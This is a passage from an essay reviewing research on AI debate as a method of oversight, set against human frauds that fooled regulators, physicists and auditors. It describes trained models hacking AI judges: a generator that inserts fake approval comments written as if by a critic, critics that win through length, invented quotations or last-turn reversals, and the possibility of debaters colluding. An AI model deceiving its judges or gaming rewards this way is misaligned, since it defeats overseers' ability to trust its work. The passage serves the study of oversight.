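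This is weak evidence that falsehoods persuade better. After correction for the number of tests, the gap within uniform juries of three could be due to chance, but the difference in the gap between uniform and mixed juries of seven holds up. The clearest effect in uniform juries of three was conformity. During discussion, 25% of minority jurors changed their answer, compared with 8% of majority jurors. Jurors who join the majority may be responding to its size rather than its arguments.

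The choice of models may also explain the reversal. Every uniform jury consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged alone with instructions to hold a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with debate. Under the same instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, and GPT-4o's from 17.7% to 26.8%. Mixed juries included both of these models, so wrong minorities may have given way more often because some jurors held their assigned beliefs less firmly. Jurors in mixed juries also had different invented backgrounds. Testing uniform juries of Gemini 2.5 Pro would help show whether diversity itself makes the difference.

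### Whether truth wins because it is true

If a judge already leans towards the right answer, the debater defending it will usually win, however good the arguments are. An AI judge that already knows 85% of the answers could ignore every debate and still side with the correct debater at least 85% of the time, which would make the truth look persuasive.

Counting how many people switch in each direction doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose people who half know a subject answer the same question twice, with an independent 63% chance of being right each time. Without being told anything, 63% of those who start wrong will switch to the right answer, while only 37% of those who start right will switch to the wrong one. Their overall accuracy stays at 63%. Better evidence would be that accuracy rises more among people who hear a debate than among similar people who think again without hearing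 one.

Hiding the story from judges addresses their prior leanings more directly. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates. A stricter test would keep the question, the two answers and the debaters the same but use two versions of each story, with a few sentences changed to swap the right and wrong answers. If judges mostly chose the right answer with both versions, their prior leanings couldn't be the reason.

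Researchers could then repeat the test without verified quotations. If debaters defending the correct answer stopped winning more often, their advantage would have come from evidence the judge could trust, and debate would offer much less protection on questions where such evidence is scarce. Researchers would also need debaters that had practised equally hard at defending correct and incorrect answers, to rule out reluctance to lie as the cause of the advantage.

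## Training debaters against each other

In most of these experiments, the debaters had never trained against their judges. At most, researchers picked the most persuasive of a few drafts. Training tests the judge harder, because debaters argue before it thousands of times and adjust to its verdicts, so they can find weaknesses in its judgement that a few hundred debates would never reveal. Training might help judges reach the right answer if honest debaters gain more from it than dishonest ones, or it might teach both sides tricks that work whoever is right.

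*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, an early study by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, found that training a model to win debates made the judge's verdicts about 4 percentage points more accurate. The model, which had 8 billion parameters, argued about stories that the judge couldn't read. The researchers assigned it a right or wrong answer to defend and rewarded it according to the judge's confidence in that answer. When they trained a lone consultant in the same way, the judge accepted its answers more often (50% of the time, up from 36%) but was no more accurate.

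The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the stories as they had before training, which gave the judge more evidence. Their replies hardly mattered, since the judge did equally well with one-turn debates, in which neither side could answer the other. The result is therefore better evidence that quotations a judge can trust are valuable than that lies are easy to refute.

### A generator with no opponent

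In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more demanding test. A generator of roughly the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash answered competition-style mathematics problems, and a judge decided whether each final answer was right. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers kept unchanged throughout. They hid no text from the judge and assigned nobody a side.

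They first trained the generator with no opponent. Its reward kept rising, while its accuracy rose briefly and then fell. It learned to add comments to its solutions, written as if by the judge or a critic who had already approved them. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

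In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, one at a time, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch the secretary mentions having typed letter 8. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters. The generator answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch. The right answer is 704, since the secretary might already have typed letter 9 or might receive it later in the afternoon. The judge accepted the generator's solution, which included the remark "Bob can't find flaws", although Bob, the critic in other versions of the experiment, took no part in this one.

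The generator's persuasion also seems to have generalised better than its mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained it with the answer key, its reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones. The difference was smaller when they used the judge's verdicts as the reward. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many problems, while the mathematics needed varies more from problem to problem. If so, a generator can reuse one trick on more problems than one piece of mathematical knowledge.

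### Adding a critic

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read each solution and wrote an objection for the judge to consider. The generator's reward was still the share of the judge's verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the rest. The judge's verdicts now matched the truth about equally well for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The best accuracy on new problems was:

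| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Judge, no critic** | 72.6% |
| **Judge, with critic** | 74.7% |
| **Answer key** | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues describe this as recovering about 45% of the performance gap. Using their unrounded figures, the calculation is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

Training with the judge alone scored 4.67 points lower than training on the true answers, and adding the critic recovered 2.11 of those points, or about 45%. That percentage is uncertain because the result for training on the true answers comes from a single run. If that method's real peak were 75.9%, the low end of its uncertainty range, the critic would have closed about 66% of the gap.

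The stability may matter more than the two points, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and stop training there. But the debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the generator to solve problems. Slower learning could therefore explain some of the delay before any hacking. A run with no critic at the lower rate would help show how much.

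### A weaker judge and a right of reply

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. The generator hacked this judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator reply to the critic helped more. With both, the generator trained with the weakened judge became nearly as accurate as the one trained with the ordinary judge and only a critic. The reply made no difference with the ordinary judge, which already resisted hacking well.

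Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing in debates without training. The transcripts cast some doubt on whether replies become useful once debaters have practised. The critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the generator responded with capital letters and accusations. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it heard a reply, but neither debater had learned to argue in the way the designers hoped.

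### Keeping the critic from winning everything

All of these debate runs limited how much the critic could write. Kenton and colleagues had added the critic to stop the generator from hacking the judge, but in preliminary runs without a limit, the critic hacked the judge by writing much longer objections. The judge favoured longer text, so the critic soon won on almost every problem and the generator's accuracy collapsed, as they explain in a post about the work.

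They fixed this by penalising critiques of more than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Accuracy was similar at all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Most of the critics had instructions to confirm correct solutions. These critics often did so early in training but rarely later, because agreeing with the generator reduced their reward.

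A critic that wins too often doesn't always ruin the generator's training. What matters is whether right answers still earn more than wrong ones. Suppose the generator is right 80% of the time:

| Judge | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Verdicts that are correct | Advantage of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weighs objections well** | 90% | 20% | 88% | 70 points |
| **Often gives in to the critic** | 30% | 5% | 43% | 25 points |
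| **Always sides with the critic** | 0% | 0% | 20% | None |

The judge that often gives in is wrong more than half the time, but the generator still does better by being right. If the critic always wins, the generator gains nothing by solving the problem.

The word limits matter to the dispute about truth's advantage because, without them, debaters could easily convince the judge that a solution was wrong, whether or not it was. The honest side did well only after people had changed the rules to help it. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training with current models and rules. Designing the rules so that truth wins is reasonable, just as courts limit what lawyers may do. But the claim that truth can win under such rules is weaker than the claim that lying is naturally harder than refuting a lie.

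The critic has an advantage because it moves second and can adapt its objection to the solution, while the generator has to write something that will survive any objection. Kenton and colleagues are not very concerned about this, or even about the critic lying, because they intend to keep only the generator's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the ideal critic to a determined defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. In practice, their critic mixed real objections with demands that the judge rule against a "catastrophic" flaw.

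A short critique can be enough to expose a flawed solution. In one debate, the generator calculated the minimum of an expression using a value that no three real numbers could produce. The critic pointed this out in a few sentences, and the judge checked the claim and rejected the solution. Explaining a subtler flaw might take more than the 150 words allowed, in which case the limit would favor the wrong answer.

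The limit would also be hard to choose without an answer key. If a critic wins 95% of its debates, it may be hacking the judge, or the generator may be wrong 95% of the time. Developers could tell which was happening on mathematics problems, but not on the tasks for which they need a judge.

Another experiment suggests that learning to convince a judge of the correct answer is harder than learning to recognize it. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, which it learned to do well. When they instead rewarded a critic for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the critic's arguments changed the judge's verdicts too rarely, or that the verdicts were too noisy.

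*RLAC* (2025) describes a way to keep persuasion out of the critic's reward. The critic names one claim in the generator's output that is probably wrong, such as a date in a biography, and an external validator checks it. Inventing a flaw gains the critic nothing if the validator is reliable. But this only works for claims that an external validator can check.

### Why other experiments disagree

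At about the same time, another team ran a mathematics experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss as the closest comparison to their own. It used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as both generator and critic. The generator became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to make spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In a version where the critic spoke twice, it learned to call the solution correct in its first turn and wrong in its last, when the generator could no longer reply.

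Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the problems used. The Qwen model could already solve most of them, so the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. A critic that mostly sees correct solutions has few real mistakes to find and may learn to invent them. The Google DeepMind team used harder problems and more capable models. Its tight word limits probably mattered too, since its critic hacked the judge without them. Critics learned to hack judges in both experiments, and the main difference was how far the rules limited this.

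Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the question without changing any model's weights. For each of 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs, it collected 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. It could then imitate training by selecting the solutions, critiques or replies that did best with a weaker judge.

On the programming problems, selecting solutions with no critic raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this. But choosing the most persuasive of ten critiques was no better than picking one at random, within the margin of error. Adding a reply improved accuracy on programs and puzzles but reduced it on proofs. Competition between two improving debaters is central to the case for debate, but it may be unnecessary if an ordinary critic is enough.

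Yet in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics that didn't learn did no better than no critic. Different methods may explain the disagreement. Selecting among solutions to one problem can't teach a generator a trick that works on every problem, such as pretending to be the judge. A generator in training can learn such tricks, including ones that beat a fixed critic, so the critic may have to keep learning too. Arcadia Alignment also warns that its samples were too small to detect modest benefits from better critiques.

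In one of its examples, a critique wins for the wrong reason. A program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two arms, each one step long, the program's formula gives 6. The critique that fully convinced the judge put the answer at 4. The real answer is 5 (one step to the first tip, one back, and an average of three more to reach the other tip), so the program was wrong, as the critique claimed, but the critique's own figure was wrong too. Another critique arrived at 6, concluded that the formula happened to match, and left the judge thinking that the program was probably right.

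Debaters in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues had a better way to win than debaters in any of these tasks, because they could quote evidence from the stories that the judge hadn't seen. A critic of a mathematics solution has no hidden evidence to reveal, so it has to find a flaw or make one up.

### Beyond mathematics

A mathematics problem has one right answer, and the judge can try to work it out. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the judge could solve 66.7% of the new problems by itself. The generator reached 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key, so it was at most about 11 points ahead of the judge. Nobody knows whether a critic would protect a judge that could solve almost none of the problems. The two models also came from the same family, and may have been more alike than a person and a far more capable AI system would be.

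A judge can check less by calculation when assessing a research plan or the quality of an essay, and so has less protection against a confident objection. Kenton and colleagues propose testing such tasks by training small models and treating a more powerful model's opinion as the correct answer. This would miss any falsehood that also convinced the more powerful model.

Human judges are also untested against debaters trained to convince them. People in the experiments by Carro and colleagues became more accurate after debates, but the debaters had no such training. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, people who relied on physical or concrete evidence tended to judge more accurately, although the samples were small. Trained debaters might learn to supply more of that evidence, or to make invented evidence sound more concrete. Kenton and colleagues expect people to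 design the rules and audit the results rather than give the verdicts in training, since a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens.

Debate also depends on both sides trying to win. Kenton and colleagues point out that already misaligned systems could cooperate to fool the judge, and propose starting training before a model is likely to do this. In one run with the weakened judge, they told the generator to give wrong answers and the critic to defend wrong answers and attack right ones. The generator learned to ignore its instruction, and its accuracy peaked at roughly the same level as in debate without these instructions, although the judge's verdicts were less reliable. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, and leave for future work models that have learned to behave badly instead of being told to.

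## Frauds that convinced expert overseers

Some fraudsters have spent years finding out what experts will accept, while no AI debater has yet trained against human experts for that long. The fraudsters' cases let us compare the effort of faking an achievement with the effort of achieving it. Three of the four cases below are frauds. The fourth is a paper that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) disowned without saying publicly what was wrong with it.

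### Bernard Madoff and his regulator

Madoff, a prominent New York stockbroker, also managed money for private clients. He told them he bought shares in large companies and limited the risk with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at an agreed price. In fact, he made no trades for them and paid withdrawals out of other clients' deposits, a Ponzi scheme. The ABA Journal put its size at $65 billion, but that includes profits Madoff invented. *A Message from SIPA Trustee Irving H. Picard* puts the amount taken from customers at about $20 billion. Madoff said he started in the early 1990s, though according to The Jewish Press (2024) a former trader testified that the false records went back to the early 1970s. The scheme lasted until December 2008.

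The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was supposed to catch this kind of fraud. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) summarised for the Senate the SEC inspector general's report on why it hadn't. Between 1992 and 2008, the SEC received six substantial complaints about Madoff and responded with three examinations and two investigations, carried out by relatively inexperienced staff. A follow-up report, the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), found that two of the examination teams had nobody with the expertise to recognise signs of fraud.

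Keeping the story consistent took a lot of work. The SEC (2009) alleged that two programmers helped Madoff for more than 15 years, using 225 special programs to produce thousands of pages of false trading records. Some of these records imitated reports from the Depository Trust Company, an independent body that records who holds which shares. The U.S. Department of Justice said that other programs changed the names of account holders, to help explain why the SEC wouldn't find the clients' shares at the depository. According to the SEC, the programmers told Madoff in 2006 that they would no longer lie for him, but then accepted pay rises of nearly 25% and bonuses of more than $60,000 each, and didn't ask for more because a larger sum might have looked suspicious.

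One request to the depository would probably have exposed all of this. SEC staff came close to making such a check several times, as Kotz describes:

| When | What SEC staff did | Where they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| **1992** | Sought the depository's records of Madoff's holdings | Got them from Madoff, not the depository |
| **2004** | Drafted a letter asking an industry body for independent trading data | Never sent it, because the data would take too long to review |
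| **2005** | Asked a firm that Madoff said he used to clear trades | Did nothing when it reported no transactions in the period |
| **From 2006** | Learned from the industry body that Madoff had no options on a particular date | Took no further steps |

In 2006 Madoff gave the SEC his account number at the depository. According to the ABA Journal, he later told the office of SEC inspector general David Kotz, "I thought it was the end, game over." But nobody at the SEC called the depository to check the account.

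The staff hadn't understood what they were looking for. The two examinations in 2004 and 2005 concentrated on whether Madoff was trading ahead of his customers' orders, and the investigation that followed was mostly about whether he should register as an investment adviser. Staff caught him in contradictions, asked him to explain them, and accepted his answers. Different offices ran the two examinations, and neither knew about the other's until Madoff mentioned it. One team thought it might face legal liability if it contacted the funds that sent Madoff their clients' money. Kotz found no evidence that bribes, personal ties or pressure from senior officials had influenced the staff's work.

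The inspector general's consultants later repeated parts of the examinations. They compared a few days of trades on one group of clients' statements with the trades Madoff's firm had actually settled, and concluded that following up on this comparison would probably have revealed the fraud. The fraud ended only when the 2008 financial crisis left Madoff without the money to pay investors and he confessed.

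### Jan Hendrik Schön and his fellow physicists

The physicists who judged Schön were experts. He worked at Bell Labs, a famous industrial laboratory, and for more than two years he reported spectacular results with carbon-based materials, which appeared to work as superconductors, lasers and single-molecule transistors. Eight journals published papers of his that turned out to be tainted, and his co-authors included a distinguished senior physicist, Bertram Batlogg.

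In 2002 Bell Labs asked a committee to investigate Schön's work. *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) covers 24 allegations and finds misconduct in 16. Schön had used the same data to represent different materials, copied parts of curves from one graph to another, and plotted mathematical formulas as if they were measurements. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) describes a graph in which two curves, meant to come from separate measurements, were identical except at one point once the committee divided one of them by 3.96. Schön admitted replacing some data with a formula because he felt "a smoother curve would look much better", but maintained that he had observed the effects he reported.

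Unlike Madoff, who had to produce records for others to inspect, Schön avoided contradictions mostly by having almost no records. He made nearly all the devices and measurements alone, and no colleague witnessed any of the most important results. He kept no proper laboratory notes and had deleted almost all of his original data, reportedly because his computer was short of memory. The devices had been damaged or thrown away. A crucial machine was in Konstanz, Germany, where he had done his doctorate, and it no longer produced the results he had reported.

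Watching Schön make and measure one device would have been an easy check. Batlogg had asked for more data and experimental details but never went to Konstanz to see the work. Another co-author, Christian Kloc, supplied crystals to groups around the world and said he couldn't watch all of them make their measurements. Donald Levy, who edited a chemistry journal, told Physics Today that referees have to assume good faith, because evaluating a paper becomes nearly impossible once you admit the possibility of fraud.

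Referees also usually see one paper at a time, and much of the evidence was in similarities between papers. If the 25 papers under suspicion had four graphs each, a reader would have had 4,950 pairs to compare. A computer can do this easily, but a referee wouldn't do it by eye without a reason to look.

Other laboratories' failure to reproduce Schön's results gave people a reason to doubt them, but only slowly, because a failed replication could mean either that the result was false or that Schön was better at a difficult technique. Bell Labs managers heard about problems with his work in autumn 2001 and attributed them to sloppiness. In spring 2002, physicists inside and outside the company noticed the matching graphs, which were much harder to explain innocently. Bell Labs released the committee's report that September and fired him.

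### Wirecard and its auditors

EY, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard without reservation for almost a decade. On paper, half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profit came from a business that relied on partner companies in Asia to process payments, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*. In June 2020 Wirecard disclosed that €1.9 billion in cash linked to this business didn't exist, and it became insolvent soon afterwards. Its administrator later concluded that the partner business had probably never existed.

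Asking the banks directly was an easy way for Wirecard's auditor, EY, to check how much money the company had. A German parliamentary committee appointed the auditor Martin Wambach to examine EY's work. Going Concern's *German Investigator Can Confidently Prove EY Was Unbelievably Bad At Auditing Wirecard* quotes an unnamed person familiar with his secret report, who said that EY had relied on evidence from the company instead of neutral third parties such as banks. The report listed about 11 occasions when EY had failed to take steps that might have uncovered the fraud.

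City A.M.'s *German MPs fail in bid to publish ‘dynamite’ report on EY’s Wirecard audits* reports that a federal court rejected a parliamentary committee's attempt to publish the unredacted report. Committee member Cansel Kiziltepe said that EY "could and should have noticed the accounting fraud", according to the Daily Herald. In 2020, EY described the fraud as elaborate and sophisticated, involving several parties around the world.

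The Financial Times had published doubts about Wirecard for years. In April 2020 another accounting firm, KPMG, reported after a special audit that it couldn't confirm the Asian revenue was real. Two months later, two banks in the Philippines said documents showing Wirecard's money in their accounts were false. Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, went on trial in Munich in December 2022 and denied the charges.

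### A study of an unnamed company

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper about an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. The paper claimed that teams using an AI tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted* (2025). Gizmodo's *MIT Backs Away From Paper Claiming Scientists Make More Discoveries with AI* reports that the result "floored" professors in the field. The European Central Bank cited the paper, and Toner-Rodgers submitted it to a leading economics journal.

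MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (16 May 2025) that it had no confidence in the data or the research, and that the author was no longer at the university. It cited student privacy laws and didn't say what its review had found. People outside MIT therefore can't know exactly what was false, or how much work it took to produce.

The paper's early readers were experts in economics, but judging it also required knowledge of how companies develop materials. Asking the company whether the study had taken place would have been an easy check, but ordinary readers couldn't do this because Toner-Rodgers had not named the company. The omission wouldn't have seemed strange, since companies often give economists data on condition of anonymity.

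Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two of the economists thanked in the paper, said they had developed concerns over time and taken them to MIT. MIT began a confidential review in early February 2025, about two months after the paper became public. Keeping the review confidential allowed the paper to continue influencing people for three more months. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a report for the US Congress that cited the paper in late March.

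### The effort of faking and the effort of doing

These cases seem to support the pessimists about AI oversight, but only if several further claims are true:

- Faking the achievement took less effort than the real thing.
- The judges made a serious effort to check and were still fooled.
- Known frauds are a fair guide to how often deception works.
- An AI system in training is in a similar position to a fraudster.

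The claim about effort holds up well:

| Case | The real achievement | The imitation |
|---|---|---|
| **Madoff** | Steady gains for years, whatever the market did | False records from 225 programs, and other clients' money |
| **Schön** | Devices that nobody else could build | Copied curves and formulas |
| **Wirecard** | A profitable business in Asia with €1.9 billion in cash | False documents |
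| **Toner-Rodgers** | Records of how a new tool affected 1,000 researchers | Not publicly known |

Madoff could not have made the trades he claimed. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who investigated him for nine years, testified that Madoff would have needed several times as many options as existed in the entire market (House Committee on Financial Services, *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures*, 2009). Madoff could therefore win approval only by deception.

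Schön's devices may also have been impossible. The superconductivity he reported needed an insulating layer that could withstand an electric field of up to 80 million volts per centimetre. Researchers trying to reproduce his work managed about 15 million. Even in Schön's own manuscript on the technique, the values centred on 23 million, with a precision that would have taken about 5,000 measurements. The committee couldn't say whether any of the reported effects were real, because no original data or devices were left to test. Schön could multiply a curve by 3.96 in seconds, but he might not have been able to make the device even with years of honest work.

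Frauds like these are easier than extraordinary success, but not necessarily easier than ordinary honest work. An honest fund manager with average returns would also have passed an SEC examination, without false records or hush money. Madoff needed to lie because he was promising something he couldn't deliver. The comparison is therefore most relevant to AI systems when developers ask for results beyond the systems' abilities, since a system that can do the task may have no such reason to fake it.

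Schön's low effort also helped to expose him, because he reused the same noise in different graphs and others could match them. Fabricating each data set separately would have taken more time, though probably still much less than building the devices. Madoff had less choice about how much effort to make, since his clients included retirees who checked that their statements added up to the penny. He had to keep up that work for as long as the fraud lasted, which fits the idea that keeping a lie consistent takes effort.

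### Checks that nobody made

The cases are much weaker evidence that the judges checked seriously. The SEC never confirmed Madoff's trades with an independent party. Nobody watched Schön's key experiments. EY reportedly relied on the company's own statements about money that a bank could have confirmed or denied. The judges could have found the flaws in these lies, unlike the flaw in an obfuscated argument, which is too hard for anyone to find. In most cases, they could have done so without understanding the fraud. For example, a clerk who knew nothing about options could have asked the depository what Madoff owned.

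These checks were powerful because someone else held a record the fraudster couldn't alter, but the record had to come directly from that person. In 1992, the SEC lost this protection by getting the depository's records through Madoff, who could have changed them. The false bank documents at Wirecard exploited the same weakness.

Overseers don't have time to confirm everything with outside sources, but even occasional random checks can catch long frauds. Suppose a regulator picks 5% of investment managers at random each year and asks the depository about their holdings. A fraud lasting 16 years has a 56% chance of being checked at least once. If the regulator picks 20% a year, the chance is 97%. Because the choice is random, a manager's good reputation doesn't make a check less likely.

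An inadequate check can be worse than none. Kotz found that Madoff told hesitant investors about the SEC's examinations, and that the SEC's failure to find fraud reassured them. Investors took it as evidence that the trades were real, even though the SEC had spent its time on other questions.

### Critics who were right

Markopolos worked for a competitor of Madoff's and had tried to understand how Madoff made his money. He told the House Committee on Financial Services that he suspected a fraud within five minutes, because Madoff's returns rose in an almost straight line while the market went up and down. About four hours of mathematical modelling convinced him. Looking up the number of existing options in the *Wall Street Journal* took about 20 minutes. He and three colleagues then spent hundreds of hours collecting more evidence, all from public records, marketing material and interviews.

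Markopolos repeatedly warned the SEC about Madoff from May 2000. "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud," his 2005 version, listed about 30 warning signs. According to Kotz, the investigators disbelieved it almost immediately, failed to appreciate the analysis, and turned down offers of more evidence. Markopolos blamed a shortage of people with financial experience. He also said that the SEC's New York office, which was responsible for Madoff, disliked tips from the Boston office, where two officials had taken him seriously.

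Kotz found that numerous private firms had also looked into Madoff's business and decided that investing would be unwise. They had the same warning signs as the SEC, without its power to demand documents. Refusing to invest protected their money, and they had little to gain by exposing him. Markopolos, by contrast, wanted a dishonest competitor out of the market, though he said nobody paid him for the investigation.

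Incentives seem to matter more generally. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied all the reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They mostly didn't come to light through the obvious overseers, such as investors, auditors and the SEC. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part. People were significantly more likely to report a fraud if they had access to inside information or could earn a financial reward. Madoff's programmers had inside information but were offered money only to keep quiet.

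It is understandable that overseers ignore critics, since many critics are wrong. Markopolos noted that the SEC said it received thousands of tips a year. Suppose it gets 5,000, and 50 correctly identify a major fraud. If the SEC believed every tip, it would be wrong 99% of the time, but if it ignored them all, it would miss every fraud they identified. If each tip named a fact that someone could look up in 20 minutes, one person could check all 5,000 in about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of work. Many tips would take much longer to check, but the best ones, like Markopolos's point about options, wouldn't.

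A critic's motive can also make the judge distrust correct criticism. People who bet that a company's share price will fall have a reason to look for fraud, but also to invent it. In 2019 Germany's financial regulator banned such bets against Wirecard for two months and filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists who had reported on the company. The regulator judged the critics by what they might gain, although it could have checked their claims.

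In AI debate terms, Markopolos was an able opponent with a short, correct refutation, and he lost for more than eight years. His case is evidence against expecting a good critic to be enough. Consistent with this, Elasky and colleagues found that AI judges benefited from a critic when they treated its objections as claims to check. A false objection can waste an overseer's time, but an objection that points to an independent record is hard to fake for long.

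### Frauds that nobody has found

A list of known frauds leaves out the most successful ones, because those were never discovered. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave economists a way to estimate how many frauds go undetected. Andersen had audited Enron, an energy company whose huge fraud became public in late 2001. Andersen's other clients then had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined them unusually closely.

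The economists looked at frauds that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, and compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. If the two groups had been equally dishonest and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's clients, then

share of frauds normally caught = rate of exposed fraud at other companies / rate at former Andersen clients

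For example, if scrutiny exposed fraud at three in every 100 former Andersen clients and one in every 100 other companies, people would normally catch only a third of frauds. The economists' best estimate was also about a third, with an uncertainty range of 24% to 45%. From this and the number of known cases, they estimated that about 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

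The assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies seems reasonable, because they showed no sign of more fraud in the three years before the collapse and no clear difference after the extra scrutiny ended. The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud is less plausible, but if it missed some, the share normally caught is even lower than a third. The definition of fraud is a bigger problem. Companies usually settle such cases out of court, so most of these frauds were only alleged, and the best estimate also relied on corrected accounts that may not have involved any intent to deceive.

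Deception seems to succeed about twice as often as it fails, which supports the pessimistic view that convincing a judge is easier than being correct. But detection depends heavily on effort, and people found about three times as much fraud when they had strong reasons to look. Many of the hidden frauds had probably survived because nobody had examined them closely, so they can't show how a fraud would fare against a careful judge.

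Famous cases are also a biased sample in other ways. A referee who rejects a fabricated paper as unconvincing may never learn that it was fabricated, and an investor who walks away from a swindler rarely makes the news. People remember frauds that were large, lasted a long time and embarrassed someone important. These selection effects exaggerate how easily experts are fooled, while leaving out undetected frauds understates it. Nobody knows which bias is larger, because nobody has counted the attempts that failed immediately.

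The list also leaves out honest work. If 10% of large companies commit securities fraud in a given year, someone who trusted all of them would be right about 90% of them. But about 41% of companies misstate their accounts in an average year if any misreporting beyond clerical errors is counted. Either way, four scandals can't show how often an expert's approval is mistaken. Measuring that would require thoroughly checking a random sample of approved work.

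### Where AI systems differ from fraudsters

Overseers of AI systems have some advantages over those who oversee scientists. Developers control the computers their models run on, so a model would find it harder to work out of their sight, as Schön said he did in Konstanz. They can save every step of its work, run its code again, and give the same task to another copy. They can also choose outputs at random for expensive checks without offending anyone. Levy's worry that suspicion would damage science, and Batlogg's view that colleagues must trust each other, don't apply to software in the same way.

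Other differences favour the generator. Madoff needed programmers who might have gone to the police, while a capable model could write all 225 programs by itself. The threat of prison deters many people from fraud but has no effect on a training process that produces convincing falsehoods. A model also gets far more practice. Schön's misconduct came to light after a few dozen papers, whereas each model in the main experiments by Lyu and colleagues produced 76,800 answers for its judge, and the only penalty for a rejected answer was the lost reward.

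The capability gap may also be wider between AI systems and their overseers than it was between Madoff and the SEC. SEC staff were confused about how Madoff's business worked, but some analysts outside the agency understood it in minutes. If an AI system produced a false result that no human expert could assess, overseers would need another AI system to detect the problem, as Markopolos did with Madoff, and they would have to be able to check that system's claims.

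The most important difference may be that many tasks have no equivalent of the depository. A developer can rerun a model's experiment to see whether it reported the results honestly, but no third party has a record of whether a model's plan for keeping much more capable systems safe will work. Random checks also help less here. They caught the imaginary 16-year fraud because it had to survive year after year, while an overseer may have to decide only once whether to rely on such a plan.
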